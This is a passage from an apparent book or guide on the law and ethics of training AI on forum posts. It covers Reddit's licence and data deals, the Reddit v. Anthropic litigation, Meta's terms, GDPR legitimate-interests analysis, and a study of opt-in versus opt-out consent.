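Reddit is a well-documented case, and much of the preference data described earlier came from it. In 2024, Reddit sent California's authorities a copy of its user agreement for people outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Under this agreement, users keep ownership of their posts but grant Reddit a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable licence that it can sublicense to other companies.

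That year Reddit added a sentence stating that the licence includes the right to use posts "to train AI and machine learning models". Reddit presented this as an example of what the licence covered rather than as a new right. The sentence was still in the version that took effect on 1 July 2026, as quoted by Redact, which sells a tool for deleting old posts.

Reddit's licence also covers any "name, username, voice, or likeness" that accompanies a post, and users give up any claim to attribution. Read literally, this could let Reddit license a persona based on the family forum's blunt regular without giving that person credit. It is less clear whether the licence covers votes. The agreement's definition of content includes "information" created through an account, which might include votes, but the rights it grants to copy, perform and display content suit writing better than voting.

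Users also promise that they hold all the rights they need to grant the licence. The woman can license her own sentences, but she can't agree on behalf of her mother or brother. Minors aged 13 and over confirm that a guardian has reviewed and agreed to the terms. Few teenagers who post about things they hide from their parents are likely to have asked them to review the terms.

### The deals with Google and OpenAI

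In February 2024, Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit $60 million a year to train AI models on its content. In the filing for its upcoming public stock offering, Reddit called users' posts "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge", 404 Media reported. Reddit also said it was "in the early stages of monetizing our user base" and put the total value of its data-licensing contracts at $203 million over two to three years. OpenAI signed a deal with Reddit that May. The companies did not publish the price, but press reports put it at about $70 million a year.

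Reddit said in a Public Content Policy published the same month that it would license public posts but not private messages or browsing histories. Licensees may not use the posts to identify people, run background checks or carry out surveillance, and they must respect users' decisions to delete them. These protections are useful, though a developer who scrapes the site without a contract hasn't agreed to any of them. But they mostly protect users from exposure, so a licensee could obey them all and still use the woman's thread to teach a chatbot when to side against a relative.

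Users can keep their words out of these deals by not posting, by writing in a private community or, to some extent, by deleting what they wrote. They can't keep a post public while withholding it from AI companies. They also can't choose which companies use it, such as Google but not OpenAI, or for what purpose, such as safety training but not creating a persona. When the first deal emerged, The Stack warned that anyone hoping to object "may be disappointed".

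Reddit communities have little more say than individual users. Since September 2024, moderators have needed Reddit's approval to make a public community private. Under the user agreement, they also need Reddit's written approval to sign an agreement with an outsider on their community's behalf. A developer who asks moderators first, as r/schizophrenia requires, still needs Reddit's permission to collect the posts. Reddit can license a community's posts without asking its moderators.

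### Whether accepting terms amounts to consent

Reddit's agreement does badly on all four conditions for valid consent.

| Condition | What Reddit's agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Informed | One sentence on training AI, with nothing about advice, personas or votes |
| Voluntary | Anyone who doesn't accept the terms may not use the site |
| Specific | A single licence for all formats "now known or later developed" |
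| Revocable | A licence that is perpetual and irrevocable |

The last row is the clearest failure, since users give up the power to withdraw as soon as they post. Whether they accept the terms voluntarily depends on the forum. Someone who dislikes the terms can easily discuss board games elsewhere. But a person with a rare illness may be able to find fellow patients only on Reddit, so refusing the terms would mean doing without their help.

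Reddit could reply that this standard is too high for a website. People use the site for free, and the company has to pay for hosting somehow. Without a broad licence, it could not legally show a post to other readers or keep a backup. Courts also enforce many contracts that the parties never read. These points support the licence as a contract, but they also suggest why accepting it is weak evidence of consent to training. Users have to accept it for the forum to work at all, so someone who only wants other people to read their posts clicks the same button as someone who would gladly teach a chatbot.

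The platform's permission is still worth having, because a developer who has it isn't breaking the site's rules and may learn of deletions that a scraper would miss. But it can't replace the users' agreement, so a developer who relies on it should say "the platform licensed this data" rather than "the users consented".

### Posts older than the terms

The argument that a platform's terms permit this use is weakest for old posts. Under Reddit's agreement, users grant the licence when they create or submit a post, so the natural version to consult is the one in force that day. Someone who posted in 2012 accepted terms that did not mention training AI.

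By 2014, Reddit's terms already allowed it to use people's posts for any purpose, including commercial ones, and to authorise others to do the same. A lawyer may reasonably conclude that this includes AI training. But consent depends on what a person could understand at the time. A user in 2014 might have imagined their posts appearing in an advertisement or a book of funny comments, but probably not being used to train a chatbot that gives advice.

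Whether users had a chance to object to the change also matters. Those who kept posting after Reddit announced it in 2024 had some opportunity, but objecting meant leaving, which by itself did nothing about their old posts. Users who left in 2015 had no such opportunity and may never have seen the announcement, and some users have died.

A cautious developer could therefore license only posts written after the platform had named AI training in its terms and told its users. This would exclude most of the archive, including the posts developers may value most because they predate the spread of chatbot-generated text on forums. A developer unwilling to lose those posts should at least ask the platform to email each old account's owner before the transfer and allow time for replies. Many of the email addresses will no longer work, and a lack of reply from those addresses does not count as agreement.

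### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit has sued companies that collected posts without a licence. It sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025. Reddit accuses Anthropic of breaching its user agreement by scraping the site with bots to train and sell Claude. The agreement lets bots crawl the site within the limits set in its robots.txt file, which specifies the pages they may visit, but prohibits scraping without written consent. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them.

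Reddit brought five claims against Anthropic under California law. It did not sue for copyright infringement, where its position would have been weak because users own their posts and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence. Anthropic disputed the claims and said it would defend itself vigorously. On 3 July 2025 it moved the case to federal court, arguing that the suit was essentially about copying. The federal Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state claims that repeat a copyright claim under another name.

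The move could have changed the outcome of the case. In copyright cases, AI companies can argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that fair use is no defence to a breach of contract claim.

Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. She applied a two-part test, under which copyright law preempts a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the claim protects is equivalent to one that copyright grants. Reddit's content met the first part, but the judge held that every claim contained an "extra element" that distinguished it from a copyright claim. The table draws on the summary in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*.

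| Claim | What Reddit alleges | The extra element |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the user agreement | The agreement restricts how anyone may access the site and protects its servers |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited from the posts without paying | Anthropic got around technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with another's property) | Bots used Reddit's servers without permission | The same safeguards |
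| Interference with contract | Anthropic disrupted Reddit's contract with its users | That contract includes promises about users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | Anthropic acted unlawfully, unfairly and deceptively | It claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it |

The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) that other websites may now bring similar claims in state courts, with or without a copyright claim. It added that nobody yet knows how they will fare.

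The order decides only which court should hear the case, though some of its wording seems to go further. The judge wrote that she "finds" that Anthropic and Reddit are bound by the user agreement, and that Reddit had met its burden of proof on Anthropic's interference with users' contracts. Rijo explains that those statements rest on allegations Anthropic has not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the agreement allows bots but not scraping, but called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain". The state court still has to decide whether visiting a website binds a company to the site's terms, whether Anthropic did what Reddit alleges, and what Anthropic would owe.

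The latest step on record is the case's return to San Francisco. When Rijo reviewed the order and the hearing transcript in late September 2026, no court had ruled on whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

Reddit filed its other main suit, *Reddit v. SerpApi*, in New York in October 2025. It accuses SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, of taking Reddit posts from Google's result pages and supplying them to the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit argues that the companies got around technical protections on copyrighted material. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan "largely declined to dismiss" the case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Another judge had recently dismissed a similar suit by Google against a scraper, leaving Google free to file again, so this legal theory remains unsettled.

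### Whose interests these suits protect

Reddit's claims mainly protect its own business. If it wins, any damages will go to Reddit, and developers will need its permission to collect the woman's post and have a stronger reason to buy a licence from it. If Anthropic wins, developers may not need anyone's permission to collect the post. The woman isn't a party to either suit, and neither court will ask whether she wanted her thread to train a model.

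The interference claim comes closest to her interests because it rests on Reddit's privacy promises to users. The promise about deleted posts matters in practice, since Reddit can tell its licensees when she deletes her post but can't tell a scraper it doesn't know about. Users gain something when Reddit enforces that promise, but they would gain more if Reddit also let them refuse the licensed use. The privacy argument would also be easier to take at face value if Reddit were not selling access to the same posts.

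The main public objection to these suits is that they close off the open web. In Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), the journalist Mike Masnick describes companies trying to restrict access to the internet and charge for it. He has since argued that the charges target AI companies but "the rest of us get locked out along the way". He also pointed out that Reddit has no copyright in its users' posts, and that SerpApi was scraping Google rather than Reddit.

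A rule that requires platform licences may leave the largest developers with the best data, because Google can afford $60 million a year and a university lab or a small company can't. In 2023 Reddit cut off data access for Pushshift, an archive that many academics relied on. Reddit promises in its Public Content Policy to keep access open to non-commercial researchers, but it decides who qualifies.

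The objection is a much weaker defence of taking everything. People can want forums that anyone may read, search and quote without wanting every forum used for training. A law that gave the writers a say, with exceptions for research and archives, would protect readers' access better than a platform's contract does. It would also be less convenient for both sides in these cases, because it would limit what Reddit can sell and developers can take.

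### The protest at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a deal in May 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI. Some contributors tried to delete their best answers. The site doesn't normally let people delete answers that others have accepted and rated highly, so a few replaced the text with protest messages. Moderators restored the originals and suspended some of the accounts, typically for a week.

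The contributors had a weaker legal position than Reddit's users in one respect, because they had published their answers under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, and can't be revoked. But the licence requires people who reuse an answer to credit its author and share adapted versions on the same terms. Contributors doubted that a chatbot trained on millions of answers would do either. Stack Overflow said that OpenAI would credit its community in ChatGPT, which is possible when a chatbot looks up an answer but much harder when it learned the answer in training.

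Stack Overflow also had a fair argument for restoring the text. Other programmers depend on those answers, and the people who edited and voted on them helped make them useful. One author's protest would have damaged a shared resource without depriving OpenAI of anything, since it could use older copies. The contributors' anger is easier to understand if they thought they were giving their work to other programmers and then learned that the site had sold access to it without consulting them. The company could not have predicted that reaction from its broad licence, which only set out what it could legally do.

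### Meta's commercial terms

In October 2026, Meta faced similar complaints from businesses, which had more power to resist. Its new commercial terms would have authorised it to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with any business account on its platforms, according to ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). A newspaper with a Facebook page could have unknowingly given Meta access to its whole site.

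The journalism site Nieman Lab reported on the terms on 15 October, two weeks before they were due to take effect. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) describes what followed. On 16 October Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of scraped content to "advertising and business products". A week later it postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November. On 28 October it promised to consult publishers, and on 5 November it paused the changes indefinitely and took down the preview.

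By then courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary injunctions against the terms, and two US senators, one from each party, had asked Meta to withdraw them. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), had opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. It was concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. The CMA has not decided whether Meta broke the law.

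Meta said that it wanted accurate information about products for sale, not news articles, and that the terms didn't change how it used web crawlers. It also said that site owners could keep using robots.txt to signal their preferences. But the proposed text didn't mention robots.txt, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*, so site owners would have had to trust the company's practice rather than the contract. Removing "train" didn't settle the matter either, because an AI feature can be a business product. The pause changed less than it may seem to, because the advertising terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to Southern (2026) in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*.

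The publishers' demands closely resemble the conditions for valid consent, and a forum poster could make them in almost the same words. Angela Mills Wade of the European Publishers Council said that uses beyond the service a publisher had requested should need "separate, express authorisation". Norwegian publishers asked Meta to respect refusals, to use journalism in AI products only under a voluntary, paid agreement, and not to penalise anyone who declined.

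Posters are much less likely to get them. ABC News notes that Meta can already train its models on ordinary users' public posts. The publishers had trade associations, lawyers and a competition regulator willing to act, and they obtained a pause within three weeks. Individual users have none of these unless the law or a campaign group helps them, so they may be unhappy with a platform's terms even though few of them have forced a change.

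### A checklist for reading a licence

A developer can read a licence before signing it, but outsiders usually can't see the text. Reddit, for example, has not published its contracts with Google and OpenAI. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer for the licence and look in it for answers to five questions.

- Which purposes does the contract name? "AI training" is too vague. The contract should list preference training, persona training and safety training separately and forbid whatever it doesn't list. It should also state whether the developer may share the data or release the finished model.
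- Which forums does it exclude? The platform should attach a list that covers support groups and forums for teenagers, and it should let moderators ask to join the list. The exclusions should also apply to archives that the developer has already received.
- What happens when a user deletes a post? The platform should have a deadline for telling the developer, and the developer should have one for removing every stored copy. A clause that covers only future deliveries would leave the old copies in use.
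- Who tells the users, and when? They should learn the developer's name and the purposes before any data changes hands, through a message on the site and an email to inactive accounts. An updated page of terms is not enough.
- Who benefits? By The Stack's count, Reddit's archive held over 16 billion posts and comments in early 2024, so Google's reported $60 million a year comes to less than half a cent for each. The woman's question and its sixty replies would earn about 23 cents a year between them. Since individual payments that small would mean little, the contract could instead fund better tools for moderators, support for the forums that supplied the data, or free access for researchers.

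## Check what data protection law requires

In Europe, a developer that licenses people's posts from a platform must still comply with data protection law. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018. It often lets companies train AI on public posts without asking the writers, provided the companies meet other conditions, which a reviewer has to check.

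### Why a public post can be personal data

Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable living person. The GDPR has no general exemption for information that anyone can read. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that indirect identification counts too, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The woman posted under a pseudonym, but a relative could recognise her from the loan, her mother's illness and the cousin's wedding. AI agents that can name the person behind an account for a few dollars make it more likely that strangers could identify her too.

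The replies can also be personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it. Vote totals are different, because they don't identify the voters.

In the same judgment, the court accepted that data with names replaced by codes may be personal for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone. A forum archive with the usernames removed is probably still personal data for a developer who buys it while the threads are online, because the developer can find a username by pasting a sentence from the archive into a search engine.

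### Why the law often doesn't require consent

Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. Private developers usually rely on another, legitimate interests, which allows them to use data without consent if the use passes a three-step test. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) accepted that this ground can support AI development, but left regulators to judge each case. Campaigners and companies both found support in the opinion, and EDRi's *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* complains that everyone sees in it what they want to see.

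In its draft guidelines, issued for public consultation in July 2026, the EDPB says that consent will rarely work for scraping, because a scraper has no relationship with the writers and usually can't identify them all. It adds that neither publishing something online nor the absence of a robots.txt file counts as consent to scraping.

The practical difficulty is much smaller for a platform, which can ask its users when they log in. The draft guidelines don't cover platforms that train on their own users' posts, but the GDPR does.

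### The legitimate-interests test for a family forum

Suppose a developer plans to scrape ten years of threads from the family forum and turn the votes into preference pairs.

The developer must have a lawful interest, state it precisely and show that it is real rather than speculative. The interest can be commercial, but "improving AI" would be too vague. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* reports that the EDPB has accepted building a chatbot that helps users as an example. Most developers will pass this step easily.

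The use must also be necessary, meaning that the posts serve the purpose and no equally effective method would intrude less. The developer needs the questions, replies, vote totals and posting times, but not anyone's profile or posts on other forums. It should also consider using synthetic comparisons, or comparisons from people it has recruited. A rich company may find it hard to show that it needs forum votes, since they add little once a developer has plenty of purpose-made comparisons. But "equally effective" is a generous standard, and a developer could argue that no alternative provides even the small improvement it gets from the votes.

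Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. The EDPB lists people's interest in controlling their data and the danger that mass collection will make them censor themselves. Sensitive or private material and posts about children count for more. What people could reasonably expect also matters. In the guidelines' examples, people can expect developers to collect their posts if a platform is open, doesn't forbid scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, but not if the platform blocks bots and states that it doesn't allow AI training on their content.

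Most old forums fall between these examples. The family forum was open in 2012, but nobody warned its members about AI, and their threads describe money and illness. The developer would have a reasonable case for preference training if it left out the most sensitive threads, tested the model for memorised text, published its sources and let people object before training starts. A persona built from one regular's posts would be harder to justify, because it uses much more of one person's writing.

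France's regulator, the CNIL, reached a similar position in guidance published in June 2025. It accepts legitimate interests as a basis for scraping, but expects developers to set precise collection criteria and leave out sites whose operators object through robots.txt or similar measures.

Developers also have to tell people what they are doing. Under the guidelines, a developer doesn't have to contact everyone individually if that would take disproportionate effort, as it would for twenty years of posts without direct identifiers from many sites, but must then publish a notice that names its sources as fully as possible. But a developer who fine-tunes a model on two years of posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, should contact each of them. The family forum has too many abandoned accounts to reach everyone, but a developer could still ask the forum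 to post a notice and message active members.

### Meta's plan and the pause of 2024

Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts, which Pesch (2025) recounts in *AI hot mess*, has been the main European test of these rules. In June 2024, Meta emailed users about a new privacy policy that would, from 26 June, let it train AI on their content without consent. On 6 June, noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries that the policy covered both public and non-public data and gave people no effective way to have their data removed later. Meta then said it would use only public content, and none from users under 18. Within days, it postponed the training at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU.

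The Irish regulator asked the EDPB for a common position, and the EDPB responded with Opinion 28/2024 that December. Meta changed its plan and announced in April 2025 that on 27 May it would begin using adults' public posts and comments, along with their conversations with its AI features. It had added a form for objecting and measures to remove some identifying details.

When noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May, it argued that Meta should ask people to opt in, and that even if only a tenth agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn European languages. That is a good answer to a claim that Meta needs everyone's posts to learn grammar. It works less well for training that shapes a model's values, because the people who agree, only a small minority in noyb's own poll, may hold different views from those who refuse.

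### The Cologne decision of May 2025

The consumer protection association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training on public posts. The court refused on 23 May 2025, after the brief review that German courts give urgent cases. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains the court's reasoning at each of the three steps.

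The judges found that Meta's interest in developing a conversational assistant was clear and present, since it was about to start training. They accepted Meta's argument that using only anonymised data, or only conversations with its AI, would give an "inferior product", and so found that it was necessary to use the posts.

When the court balanced the interests, it separated posts by date. It found that anyone who posted after 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had originally announced, could expect their posts to be used for AI. It could not establish that people who posted earlier had expected this, but it still allowed Meta to use their posts, because they could object or make the posts private and because it gave Meta's interest great weight. The court said that banning the training would undermine the EU's aim, set out in the AI Act of 2024, of becoming a leader in trustworthy AI. People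 who appear in others' posts often can't object or make those posts private, but the court considered the intrusion into their lives slight.

The court's reasoning is weakest on older posts. If the woman had posted on Facebook in 2012, the court would have accepted that she might not have expected AI training, then relied on her ability to object. But she could object only if she learned about the plan, and someone who has left the site may never hear of it. The court also appealed to European competitiveness, which is a reason to allow AI training in general but doesn't help decide whether one company needs one person's posts.

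Pesch criticises how the court reached its decision. The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator announced in a one-page statement that Meta could go ahead with certain safeguards. The statement cited no provision of the GDPR, but the judges gave it a lot of weight. They also relied on statements by a Meta product director that did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of them on the consumer association's side, and they agreed about what happened.

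Hamburg's data protection authority, Meta's local regulator in Germany, told the court that it would start an urgent procedure of its own. After the ruling, it dropped this plan in favour of a consistent European position, and Meta began training on 27 May. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application, from a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency.

The Cologne judgment is final in the urgent proceedings, but the parties can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court accepted this kind of training under conditions that Meta agreed to, but the judgment doesn't establish that a scraper with no objection form and no contact with users may do the same.

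### How the right to object works in practice

Under the GDPR, people can object, for reasons specific to their situation, to a use of their data based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. Developers can offer a broader right to object. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists an unconditional opt-out, available from the start, among the safeguards suggested in Opinion 28/2024. Meta promised in April 2025 to honour every objection it received.

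Pesch describes Meta's form as it stood in September 2025. It covered public posts, photos, captions and comments, and users' interactions with Meta's AI features. Someone who had already objected didn't need to do so again. But objecting had three important limits:

- It stopped future training only, so it did nothing about a model that had already learned from the posts.
- A private message could still reach the training data if anyone in the chat shared it with Meta's AI.
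- Meta has told users that it may still process information about them when somebody else mentions or photographs them, even if they have objected.

A member of an independent forum is in a weaker position. She first has to find out which developers scraped it, and none of them has her email address. The EDPB suggests that developers keep an opt-out list where people can identify their accounts before collection begins. Someone who posts under a pseudonym would then have to tell a company which account is hers. If the developer has already deleted the usernames, it may be unable to find her posts unless she supplies the text or other details. Deleting usernames protects her from exposure, but a developer should take objections before doing so.

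As of December 2026, the right works best against a large platform that has announced its plans and knows who its users are. It works poorly against scrapers, even though people are least likely to expect a scraper to use their data.

### Health, sexuality, religion and politics

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, including information about health, sexual orientation, religion and political opinions. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these categories also include information from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name. Companies may use such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and they also need a legal ground such as legitimate interests.

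One exception covers information that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the Court of Justice said this requires users to have chosen, with full knowledge, to make the information accessible to an unlimited number of people. The Cologne court found that a public post or account is enough. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court reasoned that an average user must know that anyone can view such a post and that search engines can find it.

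This is sensible for a politician who announces her views under her own name. But a man who describes his depression under a pseudonym has tried to keep readers from knowing who he is. If the developer or its model can link the post to him, he has a strong argument that he never made public the fact that he has depression.

The exception doesn't apply to people whom somebody else describes, as the family thread shows.

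| Person | What the thread reveals | Who made it public? |
|---|---|---|
| The woman who asks | Her own health, if she mentions it | She did, under a pseudonym |
| Her mother | Early dementia | Her daughter |
| Her brother | A disputed loan, which is private but not a special category | His sister |
| A replier's late husband | His illness, though the GDPR doesn't protect the dead | His widow |

The mother should have the strongest protection, since the thread reveals her illness and she published nothing. But the Cologne court assumed that the ban would protect someone like her only after she asked for her data to be removed from the post or the training set. While her memory is failing, she would have to learn that the thread exists and that a company has collected it. The judges weren't sure of this assumption and indicated that they would refer the question to the Court of Justice if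 the dispute went to a full trial.

Their approach resembles a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice on search engines, *GC and Others*. A search engine can't check the whole web for sensitive information in advance, so the court applied the ban only within the operator's responsibilities and abilities. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that this reasoning may help AI developers who scrape the web, but only in circumstances similar to a search engine's, and only for sensitive data that they collect incidentally and can't easily avoid. These developers must filter the data beforehand, delete whatever they find and stop the model from revealing the rest. These duties would give the mother some protection even if she never found out about the thread.

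The same guidelines make it hard to justify collecting posts from a support forum. A developer who chooses an eating-disorder community because of what its members write about the illness can't call the health data incidental. Even if the developer describes the project as safety training, it would need the members' explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research, which has its own conditions.

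### The proposal to write AI training into the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changing several of these rules in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. It would also require more transparency and give people an unconditional right to object, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

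In April 2026, national governments negotiating in the Council of the EU rejected the new article in their draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 October, they agreed on a position that restores it as Article 88 bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position.

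Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that, under the Council's text, developers could have sensitive information in their training data only if it remained there incidentally. They would have to delete whatever they found or, where that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The text would also confirm that coded data isn't personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. A developer who buys a forum archive without usernames would want to use that rule, but would still have to explain why a web search couldn't identify the posters.

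Supporters and critics disagree about what would remain of the balancing test. In *AI*, a statement of 23 October, noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" and claims that using personal data for AI would automatically be lawful. Cornelißen says that companies would still have to weigh people's interests, because the new article refers to the existing ground of legitimate interests, which includes the balancing test. On the wording as reported, Cornelißen's reading is more convincing. But noyb's concern is reasonable, since the Cologne judges already counted the AI Act's general aims in Meta's favour, and an explicit clause on AI training would give other courts a stronger reason to do the same.

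The Council also refers to the ordinary right to object instead of the unconditional one the Commission proposed. If the Council's wording is adopted, a person who objects may have to explain why her situation is special, and a company could try to refuse.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In early October its political groups were still far apart, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Civil society groups are still lobbying against the package, for example through LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel* (2026), a joint appeal to legislators issued on 19 November. Developers who start collecting posts now must follow the existing GDPR.

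### Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to suspend AI training on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais a day. It found that Meta had probably chosen the wrong legal ground, told people too little and made it too hard to object. It was also concerned about children's data, and noted that people had posted to keep in touch with friends and family, without expecting a company to train AI on their old posts.

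The authority lifted the ban on 30 August after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form and exclude the data of anyone under 18. Meta therefore had to notify users and let them object but did not need their consent, which is close to the position the EU reached nine months later. The ban did make Meta improve the notice and the form before training resumed.

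The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU. Meta paused its UK training plans in June 2024 and resumed them that September with a simpler objection form. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said it had not approved the training. In December 2024 it concluded that legitimate interests was the only ground likely to be available for training generative AI on scraped data. It also said developers should explain why they couldn't get the data another way, for example from publishers who had collected it directly from people. This expectation puts more pressure on scrapers than on companies that license an archive, though a licence doesn't show that the writers were told anything.

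The United States has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy law gives people rights over their personal information but excludes much of what they have made public, so it offers the woman little help with an open forum post. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned companies in February 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow AI training on data they already held could be unlawful. This protects people who relied on a platform's earlier promise, but does much less for someone whose forum made no promise.

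### What a lawful use leaves undecided

A developer can satisfy the GDPR and still break a forum's own rules. The draft European guidelines treat technical barriers and a site's stated opposition to AI training as evidence of what people expect. Members' shared understanding that nobody quotes a thread elsewhere is harder to use as such evidence, especially if no one wrote it down. The law also protects individuals more readily than groups. Once a developer has turned thousands of votes into a model's general tendency to recommend caution, that tendency may contain no personal data, and the forum has no right of its own to object to who uses it.

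European law also rarely distinguishes between teaching a model a language and teaching it what to value. The Meta case involved both. Meta said it wanted to use European posts so that its AI would reflect people's cultures, languages and history, and told the Cologne court that it needed the posts to train its AI on regional customs. The judges treated using the posts as necessary to build a better assistant. They did not separately consider whether the people who had shared them would accept a model learning their customs as well as their language.

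A developer can voluntarily make that distinction in its written assessment. For the family forum, it could assess language training, preference training, personas and safety training separately, stating for each what it needs from the posts and what the posters could expect. It might find that it can defend teaching a model how people phrase questions about dementia, but not teaching it to imitate the regular member who answers them.

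## Ask individuals: opt-in, opt-out and payment

A developer who wants permission to imitate the forum's blunt regular can write to that person and ask. But training a model on the forum's judgement involves thousands of people, many of whom left years ago. The developer could use posts only if their writers agree (opt-in), use them unless the writers object (opt-out), or offer payment. Researchers have tested versions of all three. The amount of data left can depend more on how many people see the request, and on how the developer treats those who never answer, than on what people think of the project.

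### Asking people in the middle of a conversation

In *Go Away*, Hudson and Bruckman (2004) studied how people react when researchers ask to record them. In March 2003, they entered public chatrooms on ICQ Chat under the name "Chat Study" and randomly assigned each room to one of four conditions. In some rooms they said nothing. In others they announced that they were recording the conversation for a study of language use, with or without an offer to leave out anyone who sent them a private message. In the remaining rooms they asked for volunteers. They stayed in each room for about six minutes unless a moderator expelled them first. They sampled 525 rooms and analysed the 137 that had a moderator and an active conversation.

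| What the researchers posted | Rooms | Expelled from | Used the choice offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | 29% | No choice offered |
| Notice of recording | 34 | 56% | No choice offered |
| Notice with a chance to opt out | 36 | 72% | 2 of 443 people |
| Request to opt in | 39 | 62% | 4 of 766 people |

Posting any of the three messages made expulsion much more likely. The differences between the messages were not statistically significant, so the study did not show that giving people a choice made them more welcoming.

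Under either rule, only about one person in 200 opted in or opted out. If the researchers had followed the rules literally, they could have recorded more than 99% of the people in the opt-out rooms and about half of 1% in the opt-in rooms. But failing to opt out was poor evidence of agreement, because a few people swore at the researchers without sending the required message and would be counted as willing.

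The study can't separate dislike of being recorded from dislike of being interrupted. Of the 77 expulsions, 13 came with a complaint about spam or advertising and 10 with a refusal to be studied, such as "we dont do studies". Hudson and Bruckman add that people in the opt-in rooms may not have trusted them to record only volunteers. That distrust would have been justified, because the study was really about reactions to researchers and involved 2,260 people who had not consented. The university's review board had waived the consent requirement.

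Hudson and Bruckman conclude that getting consent in chatrooms is impracticable and that a waiver is appropriate in most cases. They acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree about whether it is worse to annoy two-thirds of the rooms or to record people without asking. In a later paper, *Using Empirical Data to Reason about Internet Research Ethics*, they also warn against inferring what people should do from what they do.

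Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that strangers who interrupt a live conversation can't expect to get consent within minutes. A developer that wants old forum posts can instead speak to the moderators first, write to people privately and give them weeks to reply. It should get a response rate better than one in 200, but even a much higher rate may leave it with very little data.

### How many conversations remain

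Under the rule described earlier for turning votes into preference pairs, each pair uses a question and two replies, so it normally needs the agreement of three people. If each agrees independently with probability $p$, a developer can keep a share $p^3$ of the pairs. In the thread about the disputed loan, the woman's refusal alone would remove every pair.

In the survey of Twitter users, 53.4% said they would agree if a researcher asked to use one of their tweets, and 29.1% said they would opt out of all academic research if they could. At these rough rates, opt-in would keep $0.534^3$, or 15%, of the pairs if everyone answered, and opt-out would keep $0.709^3$, or 36%.

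Nobody reaches everyone, however. Let $r$ be the share of authors who see the request and act on it, $a$ the share of those who agree under opt-in, and $o$ the share who object under opt-out. Then the share of pairs that remain is

$$\text{opt-in} = (ra)^3, \qquad \text{opt-out} = (1 - ro)^3.$$

| Share of authors reached | Pairs left under opt-in | Pairs left under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 36% |
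| 50% | 1.9% | 62% |
| 10% | 0.015% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.000015% | 99% |

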